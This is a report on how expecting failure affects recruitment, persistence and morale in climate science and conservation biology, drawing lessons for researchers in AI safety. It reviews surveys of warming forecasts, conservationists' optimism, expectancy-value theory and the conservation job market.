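# Working under expected failure: what climate science and conservation biology suggest for AI safety

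## Why climate science and conservation biology are compared with AI safety

Climate science studies how the climate works and how human activity changes it. Conservation biology studies how species and ecosystems can survive that activity. Both fields have grown over several decades in which many of their members expected the world to miss the main goals. AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, is much younger, and some of the people in it expect to fail too. The older fields therefore offer a partial precedent for whether fewer people join a field, more people leave it, and the work changes when researchers believe the field will probably fail. Writers on AI have already drawn other lessons from climate, as *Notes from the other existential risk* does for advocacy and diplomacy, but this report is about the researchers.

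### Crisis disciplines

Practitioners of climate science, conservation biology and AI safety must act before they know all the facts. *What is Conservation Biology?* (Soulé, 1985) calls conservation biology a "crisis discipline" for this reason. Michael Soulé wrote that the field is to ecology what surgery is to physiology, or war to political science. A surgeon with a bleeding patient uses what physiology offers and relies on experience for the rest. Soulé described such fields as a mixture of science and art, in which tolerating uncertainty is often part of the job.

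The article's example comes from Western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were advancing so fast that the Indonesian government decided to set up national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas recommended for protection. They only seemed likely to hold species found nowhere else, which later expeditions confirmed. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981, and within a few years development around the parks had ruled out all but minor adjustments. If the biologists had waited for a proper survey, there might have been little left to protect.

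Soulé concludes in the article that conservation cannot return the biosphere to its former state but can change the rate of destruction, and that small changes in rates have large effects over long periods. He also gives prospective recruits reasons to join that do not depend on winning: the intellectual challenges are fascinating, and the results can be personally gratifying.

The medical and military comparisons are disputed. Malavasi (2025), in *Beyond crisis and grief*, objects that operations and wars end, whereas the loss of species has continued through forty years of emergency measures. People who respond to one emergency after another without stopping the decline may come to accept it as inevitable, which Malavasi calls a loop of resignation. Malavasi offers no measurements of this reaction, but if the argument is right, working in permanent emergency could wear people down whatever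 outcome they expect.

Climate science fits the label "crisis discipline" less well than conservation biology does, since much of it explains the climate without recommending anything. *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, 2021) nevertheless lists it with conservation ecology as a crisis discipline and a model for research on social media.

### What counts as failure

Climate scientists can be right about the climate and their field can still miss its practical goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Failure in climate science here means that the world passes those limits, although governments, companies and consumers, rather than climate scientists, decide how much is emitted.

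Conservation biology has already missed a set of comparable targets. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Aichi targets, most of them for 2020. *Personal traits predict conservationists' optimism about outcomes for nature* (Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues, 2022) notes that the world fully met none of them. It adds that nature would almost certainly be in a worse state without conservation work, so missing the targets doesn't prove the effort was wasted. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* is harsher, and counts conservation among five areas where life scientists have failed to bring about change or to stir politicians into action. The disagreement is partly about responsibility. That could matter for morale, because believing that one's own profession has let the problem grow is different from believing that governments ignored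 its good advice.

AI safety has no agreed target of this kind. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition that covers all efforts to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy as well as alignment, the technical work of making systems pursue the intended goals. A field defined this broadly can fail partially in many areas. But people who expect AI safety to fail usually have a catastrophe in mind, which *The bottleneck is political will, not research* says is plausibly only a few years away. Only a very small fraction of published AI safety research deals explicitly with extinction, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. Much of the field may therefore feel this expectation of failure only weakly.

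### The expectancy-value model

Psychologists' standard theory of how expected success affects people's choices is the expectancy-value model, in which motivation depends on how likely success seems and how much the person values the goal. Jacquelynne Eccles and her collaborators developed the best-known version in the early 1980s, originally to explain why girls were less likely than boys to take advanced mathematics. *Motivation, Achievement, and Situated Expectancy–Value Theory* (Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues, 2027) describes people as choosing between activities by weighing these beliefs across the options open to them. Value in their model includes enjoyment, personal importance and usefulness, weighed against cost.

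In its simplest form the theory multiplies the two quantities:

motivation = expectancy × value

In a field that expects to fail, low expected success should lower motivation, while high stakes should sustain it. Suppose a biologist values the recovery of a rare frog at 100 units and gives it a 5% chance. Multiplying value by chance gives 5. She values a job in industry at only 6 units but is 80% sure of succeeding in it, which gives 4.8, so she keeps working on the frog. If a bad breeding season cuts the frog's chances to 4%, the product drops to 4 and she takes the job. But if the bad season also leads her to value the frog's recovery at 130 units, the product is 5.2 and she stays.

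Because expectancy and value are multiplied, even a very important goal provides no motivation once expectancy reaches zero. If they were added, a sufficiently important goal could make up for any odds. Believing that it is too late therefore affects motivation differently from believing that success is unlikely. Multiplication also implies that bad news reduces motivation most among the people who value the goal most. Each percentage point of lost hope removes a full unit of motivation from someone who values the goal at 100, but only 0.06 from someone who values it at 6.

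Good evidence supports the multiplicative form, at least among teenagers. *Who Took the “×” out of Expectancy-Value Theory?* reports a test on 398,750 fifteen-year-olds in 57 countries. Students' confidence in their science ability, their enjoyment of science, and the product of the two each predicted engagement in science activities and the intention to pursue a scientific career.

But the expectation at issue in a failing field is about the field's outcome, not one's own ability. Eccles and colleagues distinguish personal expectations, which are beliefs about whether one can perform a task, from outcome expectations, which are beliefs about what will follow from performing it. A glaciologist may be quite certain that she can measure a glacier well and equally certain that it will melt. Pienkowski and colleagues also distinguish expecting a good outcome from believing that one's group can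 carry out a given task. Most of what psychologists know about career choice concerns personal expectations, and it applies to expectations about a whole field's fate only by analogy.

Theories differ on how motivation changes with the chance of success. The psychologist John Atkinson made motivation proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the perceived probability of success, a formula that *The Curious U* applies to curiosity. Motivation then peaks at even odds, because people who are driven by achievement find a sure thing dull. Slipping from a 90% chance to a 60% chance would therefore increase motivation. The difference hardly matters for a field that expects to fail, because Atkinson's formula also has motivation falling as the odds drop below 50%. *Motivation as a function of success frequency* tested for the peak in an experiment and mostly did not find it. The more often participants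 succeeded at a task, the more likely they were to continue. How long they played did fit a curve with a peak, at a success rate of 63%, but only marginally better than a straight line, and the fits used ten data points.

Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory suggests a different pattern. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* explains that people avoid wasting effort, so they work harder as a task gets harder, as long as success remains possible and worth the effort. Past either limit, effort drops sharply. The importance of the goal sets the most effort people will make, and when they cannot tell how difficult the task is, importance can determine effort directly. In a crisis discipline, this would mean that people work harder as the news gets worse, up to a point, and then abruptly do much less. But the theory concerns effort on a task, and applying it to a thirty-year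 career is speculative.

Nobody seems to have tested whether hope and value explain why these researchers keep working. Pienkowski and colleagues found no study of whether optimism increases motivation among conservationists, and their own survey did not measure motivation or behaviour. They suggest that conservationists keep going despite poor prospects because they value nature so highly. That is plausible, but the same reasoning can explain any outcome after the fact, since staying can be put down to caring a great deal and leaving to lost hope. To test it, somebody would have to measure hope and value separately, before researchers decide whether to stay.

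### Why cause is hard to establish

Researchers cannot randomly assign scientists to twenty years of hope or despair, so they rely mainly on surveys. A survey of a profession reaches the people who are still in it, which creates survivor bias. Pienkowski and colleagues recruited self-identified conservationists online and through respondents' contacts, so someone who had despaired of conservation and left the field was unlikely to be included.

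In that survey, people with 25 years in conservation were about a third of a standard deviation less optimistic about national outcomes than people with five years. Long experience of slow progress could reasonably explain the difference. But if the gloomiest members of the older generation had already quit, the true loss of hope would be larger than the survey shows. The older generation may also have been gloomier from the start. And the fact that many pessimists have long careers does not show that pessimism is harmless, because nobody counted the pessimists who left.

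Personality also makes it hard to tell whether expecting success helps people persist. Pienkowski and colleagues gave their respondents the Life Orientation Test, a questionnaire that measures dispositional optimism, the stable tendency to expect good things in life. Dispositional optimism was one of the strongest predictors of optimism about conservation, while most of their indicators of the actual state of nature and of conservation effort in a country predicted little. People's expectations for conservation therefore partly reflect their temperament. Practitioners were more hopeful than academics, perhaps because practical work attracts optimists, makes people more optimistic, or both. If cheerful people both expect success and put up with hard jobs, expectation and persistence will be correlated even if neither influences the other.

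Researchers' distress could be a cause of their pessimism or a result of it. Believing that a reef is doomed can exhaust the person who studies it, and an exhausted person is more likely to believe that the reef is doomed. Insecure contracts might cause all three of exhaustion, pessimism and resignations. Malavasi writes that researchers increasingly leave conservation citing futility, grief and despair, but gives no figures. Even with figures, the reasons people give for leaving would not show whether the exhaustion or the pessimism came first.

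Following the same people over time helps less than one might hope. In *Are Competence Beliefs or Value Beliefs More Important for STEM Career Aspirations?*, Debatin, Stoeger and Ziegler (2025) questioned 690 German secondary-school students about science and technical subjects three times within a year. A conventional analysis suggested that valuing these subjects had a larger total effect on career aspirations than confidence in them (0.19 against 0.15 in standardised units). When the researchers analysed the same data with a model that allows for stable differences between students, such as family background, the estimates became 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, with wide margins of error, and no longer supported that ranking.

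A good test would begin before people choose a field. Researchers would ask students how likely they think the field is to succeed, how much they value its goal, how optimistic they are by temperament and how distressed they are. They would repeat the questions for years, including with students who went elsewhere or dropped out. They would then compare people who have similar values, temperaments and working conditions but different expectations of success. A sudden piece of bad news, such as the collapse of a treaty, would make the test stronger if it reached only some of them. The test would also need a comparison group from a calmer science, because people leave research for many reasons.

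Such a study would have to track three outcomes separately. One is recruitment, the entry of people into the field as students or from other work. Conservation biology shows how little can be learned from growth in recruitment alone. In a 2019 interview, which Sridhar (2021) published as *Revisiting Soule 1985*, Soulé stood by the definition of a crisis discipline but said that conservation scientists "are no longer optimists". Yet by then the field had grown to include its own society, many journals and thousands of professionals. Soulé also complained that conservation had become a career path, a way to get a job and publish papers. Those jobs may have attracted people whom conservation's poor prospects would otherwise have put off.

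Persistence means staying in the field and continuing to work on its central problem. The review *You have to let go sometimes* notes that people can give up a goal abruptly or slowly and with wavering, and a researcher may abandon the aim of saving a species years before leaving the post. Research output means how much research gets done and which questions it addresses. It can change while the same people remain in the field, so counting researchers would not detect the change. For example, *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* describes ecology as increasingly becoming a science of extinction and risk assessment.

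## What climate scientists and conservationists expect to happen

Most climate scientists surveyed since 2021 expect the world to warm by well over 2°C this century. Most conservationists in a comparable survey expected the goals for the state of nature to go unmet in 2030. Both professions therefore expect failure by their own main standard. But hardly any of the survey questions were about whether respondents expected to lose everything.

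### How much warming climate scientists expect

The best evidence comes from surveys of people who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In October 2021 the journal *Nature* polled scientists who had written the IPCC's latest report on the physical science, and Scientific American reprinted the results in *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed authors from every branch of the IPCC. For *Hopeless and broken* (2024), The Guardian contacted every lead author and review editor it could reach from IPCC reports since 2018. Swissinfo's *Climate experts in Switzerland* (2025) reports a survey of climate researchers at Swiss universities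 and institutes, whether or not they had worked for the IPCC.

| Survey | Date | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, in Scientific American | October 2021 | 92 of 233 (about 40%) | Warming by the end of the century | Six in ten expected at least 3°C; 4% expected the world to keep to 1.5°C |
| Wynes and colleagues | October to December 2022 | 211 of 909 (23%) | Maximum warming by 2100; chance of reaching 3°C | Median 2.7°C; 86% expected more than 2°C; median chance of 3°C was 50% |
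| The Guardian | Sent January 2024 | 380 of 843 (45%) | Warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 | Mean 2.7°C; 77% expected at least 2.5°C; 6% expected the world to keep to 1.5°C |
| Swissinfo | September 2025 | 80 of 108 (74%) | Warming by 2100; whether 1.5°C is realistic | Mean about 2.5°C; 95% called 1.5°C unrealistic |

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems. The three IPCC surveys drew on overlapping lists, so the same scientist could have answered all of them. Pessimists may also have been more likely to reply. Wynes and colleagues reweighted the answers to their survey to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and field, and the averages barely changed, but that would not correct for this bias. The Swiss survey is a better check because three quarters of the scientists replied. Even if all 28 who did not reply thought 1.5°C was realistic, 70% of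 those asked would still have called it unrealistic.

UN environment chiefs have called passing 1.5°C of warming "unavoidable", according to *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026), an Irish Times article on a UN report. Sam Dean, a climate scientist in New Zealand, said in response to the same report that staying below 2°C also looks unlikely (Science Media Centre, *UN Environment Programme*).

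The scientists' forecasts for the century as a whole roughly match what would happen if governments kept their current policies. The median forecast in the survey by Wynes and colleagues was 2.7°C, the same as an independent projection based on the national policies then in force. That projection fell to 2.1°C if every country met its pledges and targets, so most respondents apparently doubted that countries would meet them. *Nature*'s respondents had earlier been more pessimistic. Most expected at least 3°C, when the UN's projection based on announced commitments was 2.7°C.

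Projections have since come down a little. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025) reports newer UN estimates of 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully implement their pledges and up to 2.8°C under current policies. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) gives a lower figure, a median of 2.1°C across the scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy forecasts. None of those scenarios has a median above 3°C, whereas 42% of the Guardian's respondents expected at least that much. Those respondents may have been too pessimistic about emissions, or they may believe that the climate will respond more strongly than the models suggest.

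A forecast of warming in 2100 is largely a forecast about politics, on which an expert on clouds has no special authority. Wynes and colleagues suspected that authors who study how to cut emissions would be more hopeful than those who study the effects of warming. The emissions experts did put the chance of reaching 3°C lower, at 40% compared with 60% among the impacts experts. But the groups did not differ significantly on maximum warming, when emissions would reach net zero, or how much carbon dioxide people would be removing from the air by 2050. Knowing more about the solutions apparently did not make authors expect the world to meet its targets.

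Almost three quarters of the Guardian's respondents blamed the slow response to climate change on a lack of political will, and 60% blamed corporate interests. Only 6% blamed a lack of green technology, and 4% a lack of scientific understanding. Many of them therefore expect more research alone to change little. In Eccles's terms, their personal expectations can stay high even if their outcome expectations are low.

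### Most also expect net zero

The same people seem much more hopeful about emissions. Two thirds of the authors surveyed by Wynes and colleagues expected the world to reach net zero before 2085, and the median answer was 2075. Net zero is the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. The researchers excluded answers such as 9999, which some respondents used to mean "never", but they removed only five answers in all, so including them would hardly change the result.

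Reaching net zero would be a partial success, even decades late. Charles Koven, a climate scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told *Nature* that recent research gave him hope. Scientists used to expect warming to continue for decades after emissions stopped, but newer results indicate that temperatures would level off quickly. If those results are right, most IPCC authors expect people to stop the warming, but too late to meet the Paris limits.

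The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. In the scenarios that the IPCC reviews, a world that reaches net zero in about 2075 warms by roughly 2°C, but the respondents expected 2.7°C. Wynes and colleagues suggest that some may distrust the models, or expect methane and other gases to stay high after carbon dioxide has fallen. Others may not know which net-zero dates go with which temperatures, or may answer more optimistically when a question mentions a good outcome. These scientists would seem more pessimistic in a survey about temperature alone than in one about net zero alone.

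Specialists in the economics and policy of cutting emissions also expect net zero this century. The investment magazine IPE (2026) describes an annual survey of hundreds of these specialists, whose answers are consistent with warming of around 2°C. An investors' association commissioned the forecasts.

Many climate scientists expect somebody to try a riskier remedy, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* (2025) summarises a *New Scientist* survey in which 66% of respondents expected a large-scale attempt this century. In the same survey, 64% said the remedy should not be considered even if the world were certain to pass 2°C. Only 120 of nearly 800 researchers replied, and those with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to reply.

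Scientists also misjudge how pessimistic their colleagues are. Wynes and colleagues asked each author to guess the average answer of the others, and the guesses correlated with the authors' own answers (0.62 for maximum warming and 0.72 for the chance of 3°C). Authors with extreme expectations in either direction thought they were near the middle. Someone who has lost hope may therefore believe that the whole profession has too.

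### What conservationists expected for 2030

Pienkowski and colleagues built their questions on the 20 Aichi targets, which fall under five goals. Two goals concern the conditions for conservation, such as public awareness, planning and knowledge, and another concerns direct pressures such as habitat destruction. Goal C concerns the state of biodiversity, and one of its targets was to prevent the extinction of species known to be threatened. The remaining goal covers the benefits people get from nature.

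Between July 2019 and August 2020, Pienkowski and colleagues surveyed 2,341 people who knew about conservation in 144 countries. They asked each person how likely ten outcomes were by 2030 in the country whose conservation that person knew best. They had chosen the outcomes to represent the five goals. In an eleventh question, they asked about the goals that mattered most in the respondent's own place or line of work. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the survey.

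Respondents were more pessimistic about nature itself than about conservation work. Many expected public support for conservation to grow, but they did not expect better support and knowledge to reduce the pressures on wildlife very much. Fewer than a quarter thought that their country would meet its goals for the state of biodiversity, and few expected to achieve the local goals they cared about most.

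The sample leaves out much of the profession. About 88% of respondents had been to university, over 95% answered in English, and only 164 described themselves as rangers or fieldworkers. Nearly half were academics, who were less hopeful than practitioners, so conservationists as a whole may have been somewhat more optimistic than these figures suggest. Respondents also answered before governments adopted the replacement targets in 2022.

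### Missed targets and total loss

Expecting the world to miss a target is different from expecting total loss. A scientist who forecasts 2.7°C of warming expects the world to miss both Paris limits, but also expects a much better outcome than 4°C. By the Guardian's figures, each extra tenth of a degree exposes another 140 million people to dangerous heat, so holding warming to 2.5°C instead of 2.7°C would spare 280 million people, even though both outcomes miss the target. Peter Cox of the University of Exeter likewise told the Guardian that passing 2°C would not be "game over" (Carrington, 2024).

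The questions in the three IPCC surveys and the Swiss one were about temperature, so the answers show how badly people expected the world to miss its targets, but not whether they believed everything would be lost. *Nature* came closest to measuring that belief by asking about catastrophe. Nearly nine in ten of its respondents called global warming a crisis, and almost as many expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes. But a catastrophe can still leave a lot to protect, and many of the Guardian's respondents, including some who described despair, insisted that it was not too late to act.

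Pienkowski and colleagues measured only whether people expected targets to be met. Suppose one conservationist expects her country to save 95% of its threatened species by 2030 and another expects it to save none. Both should answer that the country will fail to prevent extinctions, so the survey would count them as equally pessimistic. Someone who expects wildlife to decline until 2035 and then recover would also count as a pessimist. So none of these surveys shows how people work when they expect a catastrophe that leaves nothing to save, as the most pessimistic people in AI safety do.

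### Who is more optimistic

In the conservation survey, people's hopefulness varied with both their personality and local conditions. People in the top tenth for dispositional optimism were at least a quarter of a standard deviation more hopeful about their country's conservation than people in the middle. If the relationship is linear, the gap between the most and least optimistic tenths would be about half a standard deviation.

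The Red List Index was the only national indicator that clearly predicted optimism. It runs from 0 if all of a country's species are extinct to 1 if none is of particular concern. Respondents assessing Botswana, which scores 0.97, were an estimated 0.37 standard deviations more hopeful than those assessing New Zealand, which scores 0.62. Conservationists' hopes thus had some connection to how species were faring, but the extent of natural land, the area under protection, spending on conservation and the quality of government did not clearly predict their answers. Pienkowski and colleagues caution that national averages may not reflect what people see where they work. After allowing for all these factors, respondents who knew Oceania or Central, South and East Asia were still more hopeful than those who knew Europe and North America.

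Pessimism seems to fall with age among climate scientists but rise with experience among conservationists. Among the Guardian's respondents, 52% of those under 50 expected at least 3°C of warming, against 38% of those over 50. The gap in conservation was modest, at a third of a standard deviation. If you picked one conservationist with five years' experience and one with 25 at random, the newcomer would be more optimistic about 59% of the time.

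The contrast may come partly from who counts as young. Some 89% of the Guardian's respondents were between 40 and 69, so most of its "younger" scientists were in their forties and senior enough to lead an IPCC chapter. The average conservationist in the other survey was 37. The Guardian also asked about age and a date decades away, while Pienkowski and colleagues looked at years of experience and a deadline ten years off. Gender probably explains little of the age gap in climate science, although 49% of women expected at least 3°C of warming, against 38% of men. If women made up 40% of the younger group and 20% of the older one, that would account for about two of the gap's 14 percentage points.

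The Guardian's result also doesn't mean that climate scientists grow more hopeful with age, since survivor bias or a lasting difference between generations could produce the same pattern. Six in ten of the Swiss researchers said they had become more pessimistic since 2015 about politicians' willingness to act. Although they were relying on memory, their answers suggest that individual climate scientists can lose hope over the years even if older ones are still more hopeful than younger ones.

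## Whether pessimism keeps people out of the field

Pessimism has not left conservation short of applicants. Junior posts can attract hundreds, and people who work in conservation seem, if anything, more optimistic by temperament than others. But nobody seems to have tracked students who considered conservation and chose another field, so pessimism could still affect who applies. There is even less evidence about recruitment into climate science, mostly enrolment figures for broad subjects and surveys of anxious students.

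### The "Show me the hope" debate

The best-known version of the worry dates from 2010. Swaisgood and Sheppard (2010), in *The Culture of Conservation Biologists*, described a "culture of hopelessness" in their own profession and predicted that it would affect whom universities recruit. The article's subtitle was *Show Me the Hope!*

Ronald Swaisgood and James Sheppard later explained how pessimism could keep people out of conservation in an interview with the environmental news site Mongabay. Swaisgood asked readers to imagine a hard-working student who wants to make the world better. She knows nature is in trouble, but the conservationists around her constantly complain about how bad things are and how little anyone can do. Her outlook clashes with theirs, so she may leave for a cause where she thinks her work would make a difference, such as cancer research. Sheppard said the field would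 then risk attracting only very pessimistic people, who would make the culture gloomier and so attract more pessimists.

Sheppard wanted conservation to have a mixture of optimists and pessimists, and he worried that the field would lose it. He compared conservationists to a population of animals, in which bold individuals do better when there is food to find and shy ones do better when there is a predator nearby. He thought a somewhat pessimistic person might handle the politics of conservation better than a naive optimist.

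For pessimism in the field to spiral, students have to hear it before they choose a career, and it has to deter hopeful students more than pessimistic ones. The pessimists who join also have to stay long enough to shape the field's culture. If they quit sooner than other people, the field could become less pessimistic.

As a remedy, Swaisgood and Sheppard proposed professional rituals that would make conservationists look for good news regularly. Whiteman (2010), in *Is conservation hopeless?*, highlighted the most striking one, that journals should ask authors for a section on hope alongside the usual one on management. Whiteman also noted that their article assumes conservation researchers should be advocates, which some researchers dispute.

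The replies were mostly about whether hope is realistic. Lidicker (2011), in *Hope and Realism in Conservation Biology*, agreed that the field needs hope and suggested that conservationists list their reasons for hope and for despair. His first list had ten reasons for hope, including human ingenuity and better energy efficiency, and twenty for despair, including accelerating species loss and terrorism. In their response, *Reconnecting People to Nature is a Prerequisite for the Future Conservation Agenda*, Swaisgood and Sheppard (2011) conceded that the evidence favours pessimism. They wrote that hope is the necessary alternative, though not the logical one, because motivation falters without it. They asked how anyone could recruit the next generation "in an atmosphere of defeat".

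An obvious objection is that this concession seems to ask scientists to cultivate a belief for its effects rather than its truth. Patten and Smith-Patten (2011), in *“As If” Philosophy*, worried that optimists may stop being realistic. But Swaisgood's version of hope is modest enough that someone could hold it and still expect the world to miss every target. He told Mongabay that brutal losses would continue, and that the aim was to persuade people that nature will do better if they act than if they don't.

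The review *Understanding hope and what it means for the future of conservation* (Park, Williams and Zurba, 2020) distinguishes hope from optimism. Hope, as psychologists usually define it, requires only that success is possible and that one can do something towards it, while optimism means expecting success. If students need only hope, a field can be frank about its poor odds without driving them away, as long as it also shows them something useful to do.

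Neither side had much evidence. In *Neither hope nor fear*, Kidd, Bekessy and Garrard (2019) found that papers advocating optimism or pessimism in conservation far outnumbered papers testing either. They searched for studies of positive and negative messages in conservation and found three. One found that consumers preferred advertisements that evoke positive emotions, but did not measure how those consumers behaved afterwards. Another found that frightening messages failed to change behaviour, but did not test optimistic ones. The third favoured positive messages in policy documents, though its results depended on whether the policy was local or national.

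Kidd and colleagues wrote about persuading the public. Their objection applies even more strongly to recruitment, because none of the three studies was about choosing a career. A student who spends years among discouraged professors may also react quite differently from a shopper who sees one advertisement.

### How optimistic conservationists are

Papworth, Thomas and Turvey (2018), in *Increased dispositional optimism in conservation professionals*, found that UK conservationists scored higher on dispositional optimism than a comparison group of UK residents, the opposite of what we would expect if pessimists had taken over the field. In 2017 they gave people who said they worked in conservation an online survey that included the revised Life Orientation Test, which is scored from 0 to 24. The 171 conservation professionals in the UK averaged 15.22, and the 256 UK residents in the comparison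 group averaged 13.54. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen conservationist would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 61% of the time.

The comparison group is the weak part of the study. Only 44 of its members came from the conservation survey, where they had said they did not work in the field. The researchers took another 219 from a separate survey about optimism and gardening, then dropped seven people with missing data. The gardening survey had not asked whether people worked in conservation, so some of them may have. People who volunteer for a gardening survey are also not typical of the country. The group scored lower than two earlier UK samples, which averaged 14.7 and 13.9. Against those samples, the conservationists' lead shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.5 or 1.3. The study is therefore better evidence that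 conservationists are not unusually pessimistic than that they are unusually optimistic.

If conservationists really are more optimistic than other people, optimists may be more likely to enter the field, or pessimists may be more likely to leave it. If pessimists left steadily, veterans would be more optimistic than newcomers. Papworth and colleagues found no relationship between optimism and years in the job among all 264 conservationists in their sample, including those outside the UK. This suggests that the selection happens when people enter the field or very soon after.

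However, the result does not rule out pessimists leaving the field later. The margin of error allows for a difference of roughly one point in either direction over twenty years, which is more than half the gap between the conservationists and the comparison group. The lowest experience band covered zero to five years, so the analysis could not detect pessimists who quit after a year or two. And if pessimists left while the people who stayed became more pessimistic, the two changes could cancel out.

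The scores by age also suggest early selection. Among people aged 18 to 29, conservationists averaged 15.40 and the comparison group 12.52, a gap of almost three points. Among people in their fifties, the gap was only 0.2. Students who counted themselves as working in conservation were about 2.5 points more optimistic than students in the comparison group. But some of these groups are small, with only 19 conservationists in their fifties, and young people who answer gardening surveys may be unusual in ways unrelated to conservation.

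Conservation may select for optimists early because the field attracts them, because employers prefer cheerful candidates, or because optimists are more likely to keep applying after dozens of rejections. Papworth and colleagues recommend measuring people's optimism when they start in conservation and then following their careers. Such a study would still miss Swaisgood's imaginary student, who leaves before her first job. Conservationists could be more optimistic than a group of gardeners even if the field were losing many people like her.

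The culture may also be less hopeless than Swaisgood and Sheppard feared. When Papworth and colleagues asked about the future of conservation, 101 of 263 people chose "slightly optimistic", the most common answer. Pienkowski and colleagues found much less hope when they asked about specific national goals for 2030. A student's impression of the profession might therefore depend heavily on whether people were talking about conservation in general or about this decade's targets.

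### Why people join

Papworth and colleagues also asked conservationists to describe in their own words what had motivated them to work in the field. They sorted the 262 answers into 16 categories, and an answer could fall into more than one. The most common motive was love of nature or a connection with particular species or places (39%), followed by interest or curiosity (19%), concern about a specific issue (18%), and personal experiences such as childhood memories (18%). About 16% wanted to make a difference, and 12% wanted to protect or save something. Only three people implied that it was just a job.

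In the expectancy-value model, loving animals or finding them fascinating adds to the value of conservation work, and much of that value is available whatever happens to the species. Swaisgood's student wants above all to make a difference, but fewer than one conservationist in six gave that as a motive. Bad odds may therefore put off fewer people than the argument assumes.

Survivorship bias makes this less reassuring. If hopelessness drives away the people who most want to make a difference, those who remain will be the people who entered the field for the animals, which is roughly what the survey found.

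### Applicants and posts

Applications and acceptances for environmental subjects at UK universities have fallen recently but remain higher than around 2020. According to the Royal Geographical Society's *Data on geography at university*, UK universities accepted 1,215 applicants for environmental sciences in 2019, 1,465 in 2022 and 1,310 in 2025, which is 8% more than in 2019. Applications for the wider group of geography, earth and environmental studies rose from 48,885 in 2020 to 54,920 in 2023, then fell to 51,815 in 2025, still 6% above the 2020 figure. Pessimism might have contributed to the recent decline, but these figures can't establish that, and the earlier rise came when most climate scientists already expected the world to miss the Paris limits.

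Enrolment also changes for reasons unrelated to pessimism. In the United States, NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that the number of graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by 2.7% between 2024 and 2025, to 796,304, and the number starting full-time doctorates fell by 9.9%. The overall decline came largely from master's programmes, especially from a drop in new full-time students on temporary visas. Someone looking only at an environmental department could easily mistake a fall like this for a sign of despair about the planet.

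Biology graduates are not scarce either. *Students’ Subject Choices ‘Not Matching Up to Workforce Needs’* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports a comparison of degree choices with employers' demand in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. The comparison found too many students taking biological sciences and shortages in business and engineering.

Conservation has too few junior jobs for the people who want them. *Conservation Jobs and COVID-19*, from Conservation Careers, reports that one applicant for a one-year post as an assistant conservation officer heard that the employer had received 303 applications. Kenny's *Behind the scenes of conservation hiring* describes nearly 200 applications from the recruiter's side. *Conservation Job Applications*, also from Conservation Careers, found that job-seekers make an average of 39 applications a year and that fewer than one in ten report a high success rate.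 Conservation Careers is a careers-advice website, and people who are struggling to find work are probably more likely to answer its surveys. The sources are still consistent with each other, but they describe junior posts. Employers told the same website that they had trouble filling senior posts, and filling those depends more on how many experienced people stay than on how many students apply.

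With this many applicants, discouraging some of them changes who gets the job without reducing the number of people at work. Suppose gloom had put off half the potential applicants for the assistant's post. Without it, the employer would have had 606 applications instead of 303 and still hired one person. If gloom deters people regardless of ability and the employer can spot the best candidate, the best of 606 would on average be only about a fifth of a standard deviation better than the best of 303. The loss would be larger if the missing applicants had something the others lacked, which is what worried Swaisgood and Sheppard. In a field with more vacancies than qualified applicants, the same discouragement would leave more posts empty.

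Money is a better-documented obstacle to entry than pessimism. Mongabay's *Not all doom and gloom* (2018) reports that young conservationists complain of intense competition, unpaid internships, short contracts and student debt. According to Audubon, a US bird conservation organisation, researchers surveyed more than 1,200 early-career biologists and concluded that a wage of $20 an hour would keep 95% of the students who pursue a career in the field. Fewer than 3% of the jobs on offer paid that much. Students from racial and ethnic minorities needed about $370 a month more than white students before they would consider a job, often because they had less in savings.

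Swaisgood suggested to Mongabay that a more hopeful message might attract a more diverse group of supporters. But *Overcoming racism in the twin spheres of conservation science and practice* attributes the shortage of minority students in the relevant degrees partly to high fees, expensive field trips and unpaid or badly paid first jobs, and a more hopeful message would not remove these barriers. A student who leaves conservation for cancer research may also be looking for a salary, which a survey with questions only about hope would not detect.

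Researchers seem to think both matter. *Researcher perspectives on challenges and opportunities in conservation physiology* asked people who study how animals' bodies cope with environmental change what would draw students into their specialty. They most often named success stories, training, funding, job prospects and inspiring mentors. These are the opinions of people already in the field, and the survey did not test whether any of the five would work.

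### Anxious students

Anxiety about the environment could deter students even if they still have some hope. The best survey on the question suggests that anxious students think about climate change more when they plan their careers. For *Climate anxiety, coping strategies and planning for the future*, Daeninck, Kioupi and Vercammen (2023) surveyed 473 students in the UK in 2022, including 249 taking degrees with an environmental focus. The environmental students averaged 26.8 on a climate anxiety scale from 13 to 65, compared with 21.3 for the others.

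Daeninck and colleagues asked students how often they considered climate change in five kinds of decision. The more anxious half had about 3.5 times the odds of saying they considered it more often in career decisions (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.9). After allowing for anxiety, students taking an environmental degree had 2.3 times the odds of saying so, but the degree made no clear difference to decisions about family, money, travel or where to live.

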